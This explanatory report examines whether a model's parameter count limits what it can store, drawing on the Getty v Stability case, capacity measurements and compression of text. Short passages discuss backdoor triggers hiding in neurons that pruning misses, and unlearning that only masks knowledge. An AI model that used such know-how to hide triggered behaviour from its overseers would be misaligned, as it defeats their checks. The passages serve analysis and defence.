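# When parameter-count arguments about what a model can store go wrong

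## What is a parameter-count argument?

A parameter-count argument is an inference from the size of an AI model to what the model cannot contain. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that make up the finished model. Each parameter takes up a known amount of space. On this reasoning, the model cannot contain anything that needs more space than all its parameters together provide.

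Stability AI, a British company, relied on this reasoning in the High Court in London in 2025, after the picture agency Getty Images sued it over Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written prompts. In closing submissions quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the company called the model's weights "simply far too small to store the visual information in the copyright works". An expert witness, Professor Brox, supplied the arithmetic, which the judge accepted in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). A dataset used in training is about 220 terabytes, and the weights file is 3.44 gigabytes, which is smaller by a factor of about 64,000.

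People also reason this way about things other than copies, such as a model's capabilities. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes Microsoft's small language model as "fundamentally limited by its size" in factual knowledge, although it is about as good as much larger models at understanding language and reasoning.

Another use concerns sleeper behaviours, also known as backdoors, which appear only when a particular trigger is present: an image classifier might misread any road sign that bears a certain sticker. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) inferred from successful backdoor attacks that the networks under attack had "spare learning capacity", and suggested that a defender might disable a backdoor by deleting the neurons that stay idle on ordinary inputs. (A trigger can also sit in neurons that do normal work, as *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) found, and then pruning finds no spare part to delete.)

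A lower parameter count after pruning does not show that a model has lost the unwanted knowledge. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) points out that pruning does not selectively target knowledge. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports that even methods that do target it often mask the knowledge and leave much of it in the parameters.

### The premises

Call the thing that supposedly does not fit the target. It may be a text, a set of facts, a skill or a triggered behaviour. The argument then runs:

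1. The model holds at most C bits.
2. The target needs K bits.
3. K exceeds C.
4. So the target is not in the model.

This argument is valid if "in the model" means that the weights alone hold all K bits. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise or that reading.

C must be an upper bound on the bits the model can store, and K must be a lower bound on the bits needed to write the target down by any method. Setting C too high or K too low only makes the argument more conservative, but an error in the opposite direction invalidates it.

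*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) makes a parameter-count argument that explicitly assumes each parameter can store roughly one number from the training data. In the compressed form that Stable Diffusion 2 uses for images, a small picture is 4 × 32 × 32 = 4,096 numbers. Dividing the parameter count by 4,096 gives about 200,000 pictures as the largest dataset the model could memorize completely, and the same calculation gives about 600,000 for a larger model. The training sets were several orders of magnitude bigger. The calculation treats pictures as incompressible, which they obviously are not, as the paper acknowledges. It concludes only that the datasets should be large enough to train the models without the models simply memorizing all of them.

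### Bits, entropy and length

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Ten bits can identify one possibility among 2^10, or 1,024.

A parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts. A formula that predicts the rent of a flat as w times its floor area plus c has two parameters, w and c. Language models have billions. Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each parameter. At 2 bits, a parameter can take four values (00, 01, 10 and 11), and at 16 bits it can take 65,536.

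Entropy is the average number of bits of information in each result from a random source. It is the sum of −p log2 p over all possible results, where p is the probability of each result. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits per toss because its tosses are easier to predict, so a good code can record a thousand of them in about 470 bits.

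Entropy is a property of a source, though, and arguments about models are usually about one particular text. The measure for a single text is codelength, the number of bits needed to encode the text using a model's predictions. It equals −log2 of the probability that the model gives the text. Suppose a passage is 50 tokens long, where tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. A model that was not trained on the passage might give each correct token a probability of one in eight, which comes to 3 bits per token and 150 bits in total. A model that memorized the passage might give each correct token a probability of 99%, and the whole passage would then take less than one bit.

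Real models behave like this on some texts. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. Durs". At each step the model assigned very high probability to a single next token, and it produced verbatim text from the first *Harry Potter* book.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorization by how much the trained model shortens the code for a text, compared with the code a reference model achieves alone. The reference model stands in for general knowledge of the language. If the first model in the example above is the reference, the second has memorized about 149 bits of the passage.

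Description length, a broader notion, is the number of bits needed to specify something, given what the reader of the description already has. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2^100 and supplies the answer, a number with 31 digits. As arbitrary digits, these would take about 103 bits. A reader that can do arithmetic needs no extra bits for them, because the question already specifies the answer. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of its shortest possible description for a fixed computer, and no general procedure can calculate it. Producing a short description shows that a text needs *at most* that many bits, but a parameter-count argument requires proof that the text needs *at least* a certain number.

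### The bound that always holds

The one indisputable figure for C is bN bits, where the model has N parameters of b bits each. Each parameter can take 2^b values, so the weights can take (2^b)^N = 2^(bN) settings. If someone uses the weights to store a message, every possible message needs its own setting, because if two messages shared one, nobody could tell from the weights which was stored. There can therefore be at most 2^(bN) possible messages, and a choice among that many carries bN bits.

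N parameters at b bits each can store at most bN bits. For example, three parameters at 2 bits each have 64 possible settings, so they hold at most 6 bits and cannot distinguish 65 possible messages. This limit holds for any training method and any encoding. Morris and colleagues prove that when the items in a dataset are independent of one another, what a model memorizes about the dataset, beyond general patterns, cannot exceed the entropy of the trained weights. That entropy is at most bN bits.

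For a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the bound is 8 billion × 16 = 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it can store at most one bit for every 117 tokens. Ordinary text carries far more information than that, so here the parameter-count argument correctly shows that the model cannot hold an exact copy of everything it was trained on.

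A single book of a million characters needs 8 million bits when stored uncompressed at 8 bits per character, so 128 billion bits have room for 16,000 such books. The bound therefore can't rule out that the model stores one particular book.

A parameter-count argument also covers only the information that the weights add to the program that reads them. If that program already contained the text of a book, a single bit in the weights could be enough to retrieve it.

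### Four places where the argument can fail

**The capacity figure is wrong.** The file size in the Getty case is a safe ceiling because it is another way of stating bN. The argument can go wrong when someone uses a lower figure instead. Measured capacities vary widely. Morris and colleagues arrive at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites 2 bits when each fact appears 1,000 times in training and 1 bit when it appears 100 times. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports 0.5 to 1. For 8 billion parameters, these figures give anything from 4 billion to 29 billion bits. Each figure measures how much one training method stored in the weights, and another method might store more.

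The same caution applies to estimates for whole bodies of knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters. The estimate assumes 100 passes over the data, and in the same research the number of facts a model could hold also depended on the number of passes.

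The target is smaller than it looks. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. The compressed form that Stable Diffusion 2 works with has 4,096, which is 48 times fewer, and those may compress further. The number of bits needed also depends on what counts as having the target. Copyright law does not require an identical duplicate, as Lemley and Cooper note, and a near copy can take fewer bits than an exact one. Whatever a text shares with the rest of the training data takes little extra space, because the model has to store the common patterns anyway.

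Parameter-count arguments can go wrong by applying a true average to a single item. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, made this mistake in a legal analysis of Stable Diffusion. It divided four gigabytes of weights among more than five billion training images and got less than one byte (eight bits) per image. It correctly concluded that the model cannot be storing copies of all its training images, and it expressly set aside whether the model stores a copy of any. But its next paragraph begins, "So the model isn't storing copies," which the average does not establish.

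The average does not support that sentence. Four gigabytes are 32 billion bits, or 6.4 bits for each of five billion images. If one per cent of the space went to 400 images at 100 kilobytes each, the average for the others would fall only from 6.4 bits to 6.3. The theorem of Morris and colleagues allows this, since it limits the total a model memorizes about all the items but not how that total is divided among them.

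EFF itself grants further on that a model may be able to recreate something close to an image that appeared many times in its training data. The experts in the Getty case agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce "nearly identical" memorized images, though the High Court of Justice had no evidence that the model had memorized any of Getty's works. The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that "not all parts of the JPEG are equally or completely blurry."

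**A claim about what a model contains does not cover what it can derive or be given from outside.** A model that can multiply does not need to store 2^100, and a model with a search engine does not need to store the facts it can look up. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, compared a smaller model with search access to a larger one without it, and the smaller model did substantially better on short factual questions. A proof that the answer to a dangerous question is not in a system's weights therefore does little to show whether the system can answer it. A model's output can also lead people to overestimate what the model contains. Morris and colleagues point out that the right prompt can get a language model to output almost any string, and in such a case the prompt may have supplied the bits.

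This report therefore starts with how many bits one parameter can hold and how many a text, a fact or a skill takes. It then explains the problem with averages, how a small model can reproduce whole books, and why models store rare examples. Next it covers the argument's uses: how courts and regulators have treated it, what a very small update shows about the abilities a model already had, how much room a sleeper behaviour needs, and whether counting can show that knowledge is gone. The final sections cover when counting bits does prove something, whether a limit on model size could also limit risk, and what parameter-count arguments support.

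## How many bits can one parameter hold?

A 16-bit parameter holds at most 16 bits. People who argue that a model is too small usually assume much less, most often 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter. These lower figures come from experiments on trained models, not from mathematics alone.

### Two labels per weight

The oldest figure, 2 bits per weight, is for the simplest network, a single linear unit. The unit multiplies each of its N inputs by that input's own weight, adds up the products, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. Each set of inputs is a point in N-dimensional space, and the weights define a flat boundary through the origin that separates the "yes" points from the "no" points.

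Now take p points and label each one "yes" or "no" arbitrarily. There are 2^p ways to do this. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many of them the unit can reproduce with a suitable choice of weights. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the answer by adding one point at a time. Let C(p, N) be the number of labelings that the unit can produce for p points. When a new point arrives, some of these labelings have a boundary that can pass exactly through it. Tilting that boundary very slightly puts the new point on either side, so each such labeling turns into two. Every other labeling fixes the new point's label and stays one. Making the boundary pass through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so the number of labelings that double is C(p, N − 1). This gives the rule

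C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1),

and applying the rule repeatedly gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)].

The derivation assumes only that the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as two points on the same line through the origin.

With two weights, the unit can produce all 4 labelings of two points, 6 of the 8 labelings of three points, 8 of the 16 for four, and 10 of the 32 for five. The share is exactly one half at four points, twice the number of weights. The same holds for every N, because at p = 2N the sum covers exactly half of the binomial coefficients. For large N, the share falls steeply around this point, so the unit can fit nearly every labeling of somewhat fewer than 2N points and almost no labeling of somewhat more. Since an arbitrary yes-or-no label is one bit, the unit can learn about 2N bits, or two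 per weight.

The limit of 2N points applies to the unit's ability to fit whatever labels it gets, not to the information in a weight. Past 2N points, the number of different labelings the unit can produce keeps growing. For two weights, the formula gives 2p labelings of p points, so a thousand points distinguish 2,000 settings of the weights, or 11 bits, and a million points distinguish two million settings, or 21 bits. The number of bits can grow without limit because Cover's weights are real numbers, which can have any number of digits.

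### One number of unlimited precision

In 2018, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi gave a formula that can trace any shape by changing a single parameter. Jin and Yuan (2024), in *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters*, object that this is a form of encoding, since the parameter may need hundreds or thousands of decimal places.

Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, shows how such an encoding works. Write every value in the dataset as a binary fraction of fixed length, and string the digits together into one long number. Suppose the values are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5. With two binary digits each, they are 11, 01 and 10, and together they make 0.110110 in binary, or 0.84375 in ordinary decimals. The first two digits give back the first value. To get the second, multiply by 4 and drop the whole-number part. This shifts the digits two places to the left and leaves 0.0110,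 which begins with 01. Doing the same again leaves 0.10, the third value. Boué then turns the procedure into a smooth formula,

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) × arcsin √α),

where x is the position of the value in the list, τ is the number of bits for each value and α is the only parameter. Different choices of α yield drawings of animals, a recording of a voice that says "Hello world", and small colour pictures of 3,072 numbers each.

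The digits of α store the data, so a thousand values at 8 bits each need about 8,000 bits, or 2,400 decimal digits, far more than any ordinary number format provides. Boué stresses that the formula cannot predict anything outside the dataset and that α contains the data "without any compression". The encoding therefore saves no space. You can't tell how much a model can store from its parameter count without also knowing the precision of each parameter.

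### Fewer parameters, longer parameters

Theorists have built neural networks that use the same trick as the formula with a 2,400-digit constant. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) proves that a network can memorize any N labeled points with roughly √N parameters, ignoring factors that grow with the logarithm of N, provided that no two points are too close together. By that count, a thousand parameters are enough for a million points.

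Their network works in three stages:

1. It projects all the points onto a line, so that a single number identifies each of them.
2. It divides the line into about √N stretches with about √N points each. Two very long whole numbers belong to every stretch. The digits of one list the positions of its points, and the digits of the other list their labels. These whole numbers are weights of the network. For a given input, the network finds the right stretch and fetches its two numbers.
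3. It reads the list of positions a few digits at a time until it reaches the one that matches the input, and outputs the label from the same place in the other list.

The network is only 12 neurons wide but very deep, because the reading takes many layers. Each of its special weights needs about √N bits, so √N parameters hold about N bits in total, which is again about one bit per point. Vardi and colleagues also prove that, for any ε between 0 and 1/2, a network with about N^(1−ε) parameters can memorize the points if each parameter has about N^ε bits, and that it cannot do so with substantially fewer bits. Beyond √N bits per parameter, extra precision no longer reduces the number of parameters needed.

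Language models are transformers, networks that use self-attention to combine information from different positions in a text. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) prove a matching result for them: about √N parameters are enough to memorize one label for each of N sequences, almost regardless of sequence length. A single self-attention layer that only takes an average is enough. If every token in sequences of length n needs its own label, about √(nN) parameters are enough. They point out that storing N arbitrary yes-or-no labels still takes at least N bits in total, however the weights store them.

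Both proofs require the data points to be well separated. Kajitsuka and Sato note that without this assumption, a 1997 result of Sontag's implies that at least (N − 1)/2 parameters are needed. The weights in both proofs are also chosen by hand, and neither proof shows that training would find them. But the results do refute the idea that storing N items must, in principle, take something like N parameters. The limit in bits still holds. At 16 bits per parameter, a million arbitrary yes-or-no labels need at least 62,500 parameters, whatever the network's design.

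### What training puts into the weights

To measure how much of the space in a model's parameters ordinary training uses, researchers make up data so that they know exactly how much information it contains.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Specifying one of 200 cities takes 7.6 bits, one of 263 employers takes 8.0 bits, and all five attributes together take about 47 bits per person. They turned these facts into short English biographies and trained language models from scratch on nothing else. From each model's accuracy they calculated the minimum number of bits it must be storing, then divided by its parameter count to get bits per parameter. They had 50 sentence templates for every attribute, so a model hardly ever saw the same biography twice, even when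 it saw the same person a thousand times. The measurement therefore counts stored facts and excludes memorized wording.

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. This held across sizes, depths and widths, for the GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model), Llama and Mistral designs, and even for models without MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. After 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored only 1 bit per parameter, which was still 1.3 times as much as the Llama and Mistral designs stored.

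One pass through the data can expose a model to the same fact many times. Allen-Zhu and Li think it plausible that a single pass through a large web crawl shows a model the capital of the United States a million times. An obscure fact might turn up once or twice. A capacity figure for 1,000 exposures therefore applies to well-known facts and probably overstates how efficiently the same model stores rare ones.

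The other text in the training data matters too. When only one token in eight came from useful biographies and the rest was junk, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge after 100 exposures. More exposures shrank the reduction to a factor of 3 at 300 exposures and 1.3 at 1,000. Putting a special marker before the useful text, like the web address before an encyclopedia article, shrank it to a factor of 2 at 100 exposures. The parameters were the same in every case, so the figure of 2 bits per parameter depends on the training as well as the parameters.

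Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the parameters to 8 bits after training and found no loss of knowledge, even in models that had reached the limit of 2 bits per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. At 8 bits, the models at the limit were using a quarter of the available space, and they did not need the precision removed by rounding to recall these facts.

It can be unclear which parameters to count in a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them on any one token, so its developers often report both a total number of parameters and a much smaller "active" number. Allen-Zhu and Li's models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, but stored only 1.3 times less information per parameter than ordinary models when all parameters were counted. Estimating their storage from the active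 number would therefore give a figure about nine times too low.

### Random sequences and the figure of 3.6

A model that learns biographies must also learn some English, so Morris and colleagues used random data instead. They trained small GPT-2-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. Because the data has no patterns to learn, a trained model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits only if it has memorized something about it. Morris and colleagues added up the bits saved across the dataset and repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets. The total rose and then levelled off, and they took the level it reached as the model's capacity.

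The plateau was about 3.6 bits per parameter, although individual models varied from 2.9 to 3.9. Precision made little difference. Models with 16-bit parameters (bfloat16) averaged 3.51 bits, and those with 32-bit parameters averaged 3.83. Doubling the file size added only 9% to the measured capacity, so training evidently leaves most of each parameter's digits unused.

Every model in this experiment trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, which gave each sequence 128,000 exposures in a set of 16,000 but only about 250 in a set of eight million. By the end of training, the models had memorized less on the largest datasets than on smaller ones, and Morris and colleagues expected the total to keep rising with more training.

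They then used the measured capacity to explain how models behave on real text with all duplicates removed. For example, a model's error on new text can first rise and then fall as the training set grows, which is called double descent. In their experiments, the error began to fall when the information in the training set exceeded the model's capacity. A plausible reason is that a model with no room left to store texts one by one has to rely on what the texts have in common, which also helps with new texts.

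Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's predictions whether a given text was in its training data. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts its success from the ratio of model capacity to dataset size, and tested the formula on models with 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Most predictions were close, though in one case the formula predicted a score of 75% and the actual score was 66%. For today's language models, which train on a hundred or more tokens per parameter, it predicts 50%, the same as guessing. That prediction applies to an average text from a collection without duplicates.

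Finally, they gave models the first 32 tokens of a training text and checked whether the models completed it exactly. With very small training sets every text was extractable. As the sets grew, the success rate fell, but it never reached zero. It levelled off at the rate for texts that the models had never seen. The remaining successes were therefore good guesses and needed no memorization. (Models in public use train on data with many repeats, and people have extracted a good deal more from them.)

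### Which parameters are in the count

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (October 2026) seems at first to contradict the estimate of 2 bits per parameter. According to the paper, the number of facts that a transformer can memorize grows exponentially with its width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. It concludes that language models may have "substantially greater knowledge capacity than previous empirical estimates indicate."

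The facts are triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), with the third item drawn at random. The model is given the first two items and must predict the third. Every entity and every relation is a single token. For each dataset, a search procedure looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could get every fact right for 50 steps in a row. Each step used the whole dataset and so exposed the model to every fact once. A run could last 40,000 steps, which gives 40 times as many exposures per fact as the longest training of Allen-Zhu and Li. An automatic search also tried 60 combinations of training settings for each of two learning-rate schedules.

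The number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, a factor of about 1,100, while the width the model needed rose only from 3.3 to 19. The best fit was

width = 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09,

where N is the number of facts. A statistical test rejected a straight line and a power law but did not reject this formula. It could tell the formulas apart only because of the largest datasets: with data up to 6,240 facts, a power law fitted acceptably.

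At a width of 19, the attention and MLP layers have 4,617 parameters. The 49,920 facts amount to about 700,000 bits, or 151.6 bits for each of those parameters. A 16-bit or 32-bit parameter can't hold that much, so most of the facts must be in the embedding table, which has a row of 19 numbers for every token. With 16,640 entities and 3 relations, the table has 316,217 parameters, 99% of the whole model. Researchers who study how models improve with size often leave this table out of the parameter count because its length depends on the vocabulary. In this experiment, however, new facts bring new entities and each new entity adds a row, so the parameter count grows with the number of facts.

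Each entity has three facts of 14 bits each, or 42 bits in total, and a row of 19 parameters. That works out to 2.2 bits per parameter.

Counting every parameter, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* finds 0.72 to 1.80 bits per parameter for the five smallest datasets and 2.04 to 2.19 for the six largest. The figure levels off there, and the statistical test rejects formulas in which it would keep growing. Allen-Zhu and Li found about the same level with far fewer exposures and quite different data.

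Two further experiments in the paper support the same conclusion when their results are converted to bits per parameter, counting all parameters. The first kept the number of facts at 9,216 but changed the vocabulary from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. This left the embedding table with 48 times fewer rows, and the width had to grow from 6 to 45 to compensate. The attention and MLP layers grew from 522 parameters to 24,975, but the average over all parameters changed only from about 2.2 bits to about 1.8. The second experiment kept the width at 8 and increased the number of layers from 1 to 16. The largest dataset the model could memorize grew from 730 facts to 4,850, which is less than proportional to the number of layers, but the average stayed between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter at every depth. The deeper models also used most of their training time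 before they succeeded, so longer training might have raised their figures.

The exponential law is therefore a law about width. It may help someone designing a model, but it gives no reason to think that a file of a given size holds more facts than before.

The paper contains evidence that measured capacity depends heavily on the training method. The architecture and the facts stayed the same, but when the search could adjust only the learning rate and the batch size, as in earlier work, the necessary width rose much faster, roughly in proportion to N^0.75. The attention and MLP layers then had to grow faster than the number of facts. An experimenter with only this simpler search would have reported a much lower capacity and had no way of noticing the error.

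Results with a newer architecture, OLMo-3, suggest that a model can store more than 2.19 bits of such facts per parameter. OLMo-3 memorized 6,240 facts, containing 68,780 bits, at a width of 6, while GPT-2 needed a width of 14.3. That is about 2.7 bits per parameter if OLMo-3 has separate tables for input and output tokens, or about 5.3 if it uses one table for both. GPT-2 stored 2.11 bits per parameter with the same number of facts.

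### Loops, and a figure below one bit

Some recent models, called looped models, run the same layers several times before producing an output, which adds computation without adding parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that looping does not increase how much a model can store. In controlled experiments, looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter. The looped models were much better at using what they had stored, for example when a question required them to combine several facts. The paper's looped models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, called Ouro, match ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion on most tests. Test scores are therefore a poor guide to storage capacity, and vice versa.

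The lowest figure comes from work on grokking, in which a model first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule behind them. To study this, Song and Ye (2026) measured the capacity of their models in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, using much the same method as Morris and colleagues. They trained very small transformers, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, on up to 9,300 random inputs with random labels of nearly 7 bits each. The models stored 0.785 bits per parameter, even though each parameter had 32 bits.

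A likely reason is that their training settings work against memorization. Strong weight decay pulled all the parameters towards zero, and dropout disabled a random fifth of certain signals at every step. Training could run for up to 5,000 passes through the data, but it stopped early if the error had not improved for 100 passes. In addition, only the labels counted towards the figure. The figure is right for Song and Ye's purpose, because they needed one for models under exactly these conditions, but it would be a poor estimate for another model.

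They also report that some of their models had more than enough capacity to memorize all the training examples but learned the general rule straight away instead. This is a reason not to reverse the parameter-count argument and assume that a model contains whatever it has room for.

The last row of the table gives the ceiling for 16-bit parameters. This ceiling also applies to an adapter, which is a small set of new parameters that training adds to a frozen model.

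| Source | What the model stores | Parameters in the count | Length of training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orhan, after Cover | arbitrary yes-or-no labels | all weights of a linear unit | none (a proof) | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts from invented biographies | all | 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | the same | all | 100 exposures | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, after rounding to 4 bits | the same | all | 1,000 exposures | 0.7 |
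| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit | random token sequences | all | 1 million steps of 2,048 sequences | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit | the same | all | the same | 3.83 |
| *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, six largest datasets | random facts | all | up to 40,000 exposures | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, six largest datasets | the same | all except the embedding table | the same | 9.8 to 151.6 |
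| Song and Ye | random labels | all | up to 5,000 passes | 0.785 |
| Ceiling for a model or an adapter | anything | all | any | 16 |

### Why a measured capacity cannot show that something does not fit

Each experiment in the table measures how many bits one way of training stored, so the parameters can hold *at least* that many. Morris and colleagues write that training does not always find the best setting, so "we are only ever measuring a lower bound on model capacity." Song and Ye give the same warning about their figure.

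A parameter-count argument needs an upper bound on how many bits each parameter can hold. Suppose a model has 100 million parameters and the target needs 300 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model holds 200 million bits, and the target seems not to fit. But the 16-bit models of Morris and colleagues stored 3.51 bits per parameter on average. At that rate the model would have room for 351 million bits, so the premise that it holds at most 200 million is false.

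The figure of 2 bits per parameter recurs across different architectures and depths, with and without loops, and after 1,000 exposures as well as after up to 40,000. Allen-Zhu and Li even write that language models "can and only can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter." This consistency is evidence about ordinary training on facts, and it makes 2 bits a reasonable guess for how much a well-trained model of known size has learned. But the argument requires more than a guess about typical training. Random sequences gave higher figures, and OLMo-3 seems to have done so too with random facts. And a person who deliberately sets some of the parameters to hide something in them need not follow any of these training methods.

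These experiments can give a real upper limit, though only for one model at a time. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their models' parameters to 8 bits, the models retained all the tested knowledge. Each rounded parameter can hold at most 8 bits, so the surviving knowledge must fit into 8 bits per parameter. This halves the ceiling for a 16-bit model without any assumption about training. However, the limit covers only knowledge tested after rounding, and rounding to fewer bits soon destroys some of that knowledge.

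A model with 70 billion parameters would hold 17.5 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter and 31.5 gigabytes at 3.6 bits. At 16 bits, the ceiling for parameters of the usual precision, it would hold 140 gigabytes. An argument that the model cannot contain a 25-gigabyte archive of incompressible data therefore succeeds if we assume 2 bits per parameter but fails if we assume 3.6. Only an archive of more than 140 gigabytes is certain not to fit.

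## How many bits does a text, a fact or a skill take?

The 25-gigabyte archive in the last example was incompressible, so a model would need as many bits to store it as it took up on disk. Few targets are incompressible. The number of bits a model needs for a novel, a fact or a skill is its description length given what the model has already learned, which is usually much smaller than the size on disk.

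### From predictions to a shorter file

Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, produces a file almost exactly as long as the codelength. It turns the whole text into one number between 0 and 1. At each step, the coder divides the current interval among all possible next tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, then keeps the part that belongs to the actual next token.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model predicts them in turn with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The first token might narrow the interval to 0–0.5, the second to 0.125–0.25, and the third to 0.234375–0.25. Every number whose binary digits begin 0.001111 lies in that last interval, so the six digits 001111 identify the text. That length is the sum of −log2 of the three probabilities, 1 + 2 + 3. To decode the file, a computer runs the same model, divides the interval in the same way, and checks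 at each step which token's part contains the number. Better predictions leave a wider interval, which takes fewer digits to specify.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) applied this to the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, shrank them to 8.3% of their original size, or 0.66 bits per byte. The standard compression program gzip reduced them to 32.3%.

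The decoder needs a copy of Chinchilla, however, and at two bytes per parameter that is 140 gigabytes. With the model included, the "compressed" Wikipedia is 140 times as large as the original. This is the right way to count if the recipient has no language model. But if the question is whether a model that already handles English also contains one particular book, its knowledge of English is there in any case, and only the 0.66 bits per byte are relevant. (Small models can pay for themselves even on the stricter count. A network with 3.2 million parameters, trained on a tenth of the same data, reached 17.7% with its weights included.)

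More recently, *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combined a language model of only 135 million parameters with simpler predictors and compressed *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to 0.918 bits per byte. gzip's file was 3.1 times as large. Both this rate and Chinchilla's may underestimate how many bits unfamiliar text takes. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, and *Alice* is all over the internet, so the models may have memorized some of the text they seemed to predict.

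### A novel in bits

Estimates put the information in ordinary English at around one bit per character. Experiments in which people guess a text letter by letter give about 1.22 bits, a figure cited in *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026), which reports 1.20 for Ukrainian. More refined measurements should give lower values for both languages, according to the same paper. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used a language model instead of people and found 3.7 bits per token. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character.

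The table gives the size of a novel of 440,000 characters, or roughly 80,000 words, under three ways of writing it down. It also gives the number of parameters that could hold the novel at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured.

| How the novel is written | Bits per character | Total bits | Parameters needed | Share of a 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 8 | 3,520,000 | 978,000 | 0.0014% |
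| gzip, at its rate for *Alice* | 2.85 | 1,250,000 | 348,000 | 0.0005% |
| With a language model's predictions | 1 | 440,000 | 122,000 | 0.00017% |

At one bit per character, the novel takes up about one in 570,000 of the model's parameters. The exact number of bits per character hardly matters, because even the uncompressed text would need less than 0.002% of the model. The result doesn't depend much on the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter either. At 1 bit per parameter, the rate Allen-Zhu and Li found for facts with 100 exposures, the novel needs 440,000 parameters. These figures measure how much of the model's capacity the novel uses, and the novel need not be stored in a separate block of weights.

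One bit per character is probably an overestimate for most of a long book. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the number of bits needed to encode the next character depends on how much of the preceding text a model can see. For web text, this number kept falling as the visible text grew to about 10,000 characters, the longest stretch they tested, probably because names, topics and phrases recur and make later pages easier to predict than the first. Poems took significantly more bits per character than web pages or Wikipedia articles, and the number seemed to level off as the model saw more text.

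All these codelengths are upper limits, so they can show that a novel would fit in a model but never that it would not.

### Facts

A fact usually takes far fewer bits than the sentence that expresses it. One of the biographies Allen-Zhu and Li invented has six sentences and 333 characters, or 2,664 bits uncompressed. The facts in it take 47.6 bits. Sixteen of these are for the birth date, which has 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, and one is for the choice between "he" and "she".

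The biography also names the city where the person works, which takes no extra bits per person because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters. A model that has learned the headquarters of all 263 employers can fill in the city for 20 million people. At 2 bits per parameter, the other facts need about 24 parameters per person.

Allen-Zhu and Li also estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together have 20.5 billion words. They believe, but have not measured, that this text contains fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge (less than 0.7 bits per word), which a model with 7 billion parameters could store. Storing the text itself at one bit per character would take over 100 billion bits. A model might therefore be large enough to store all the facts in a library but much too small to store its text.

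The number of bits a real fact takes depends on what a well-informed guesser would expect. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* puts an institution's founding year at about 9 bits, since there are some 500 plausible years from 1500 to 2025, and claims that nobody can compress this further. That is true only if all the years are equally likely. If half of the institutions date from the last 75 years, a good code needs about 8.5 bits on average. The saving is small, though, and reasoning alone can't produce the year a particular sports club was founded.

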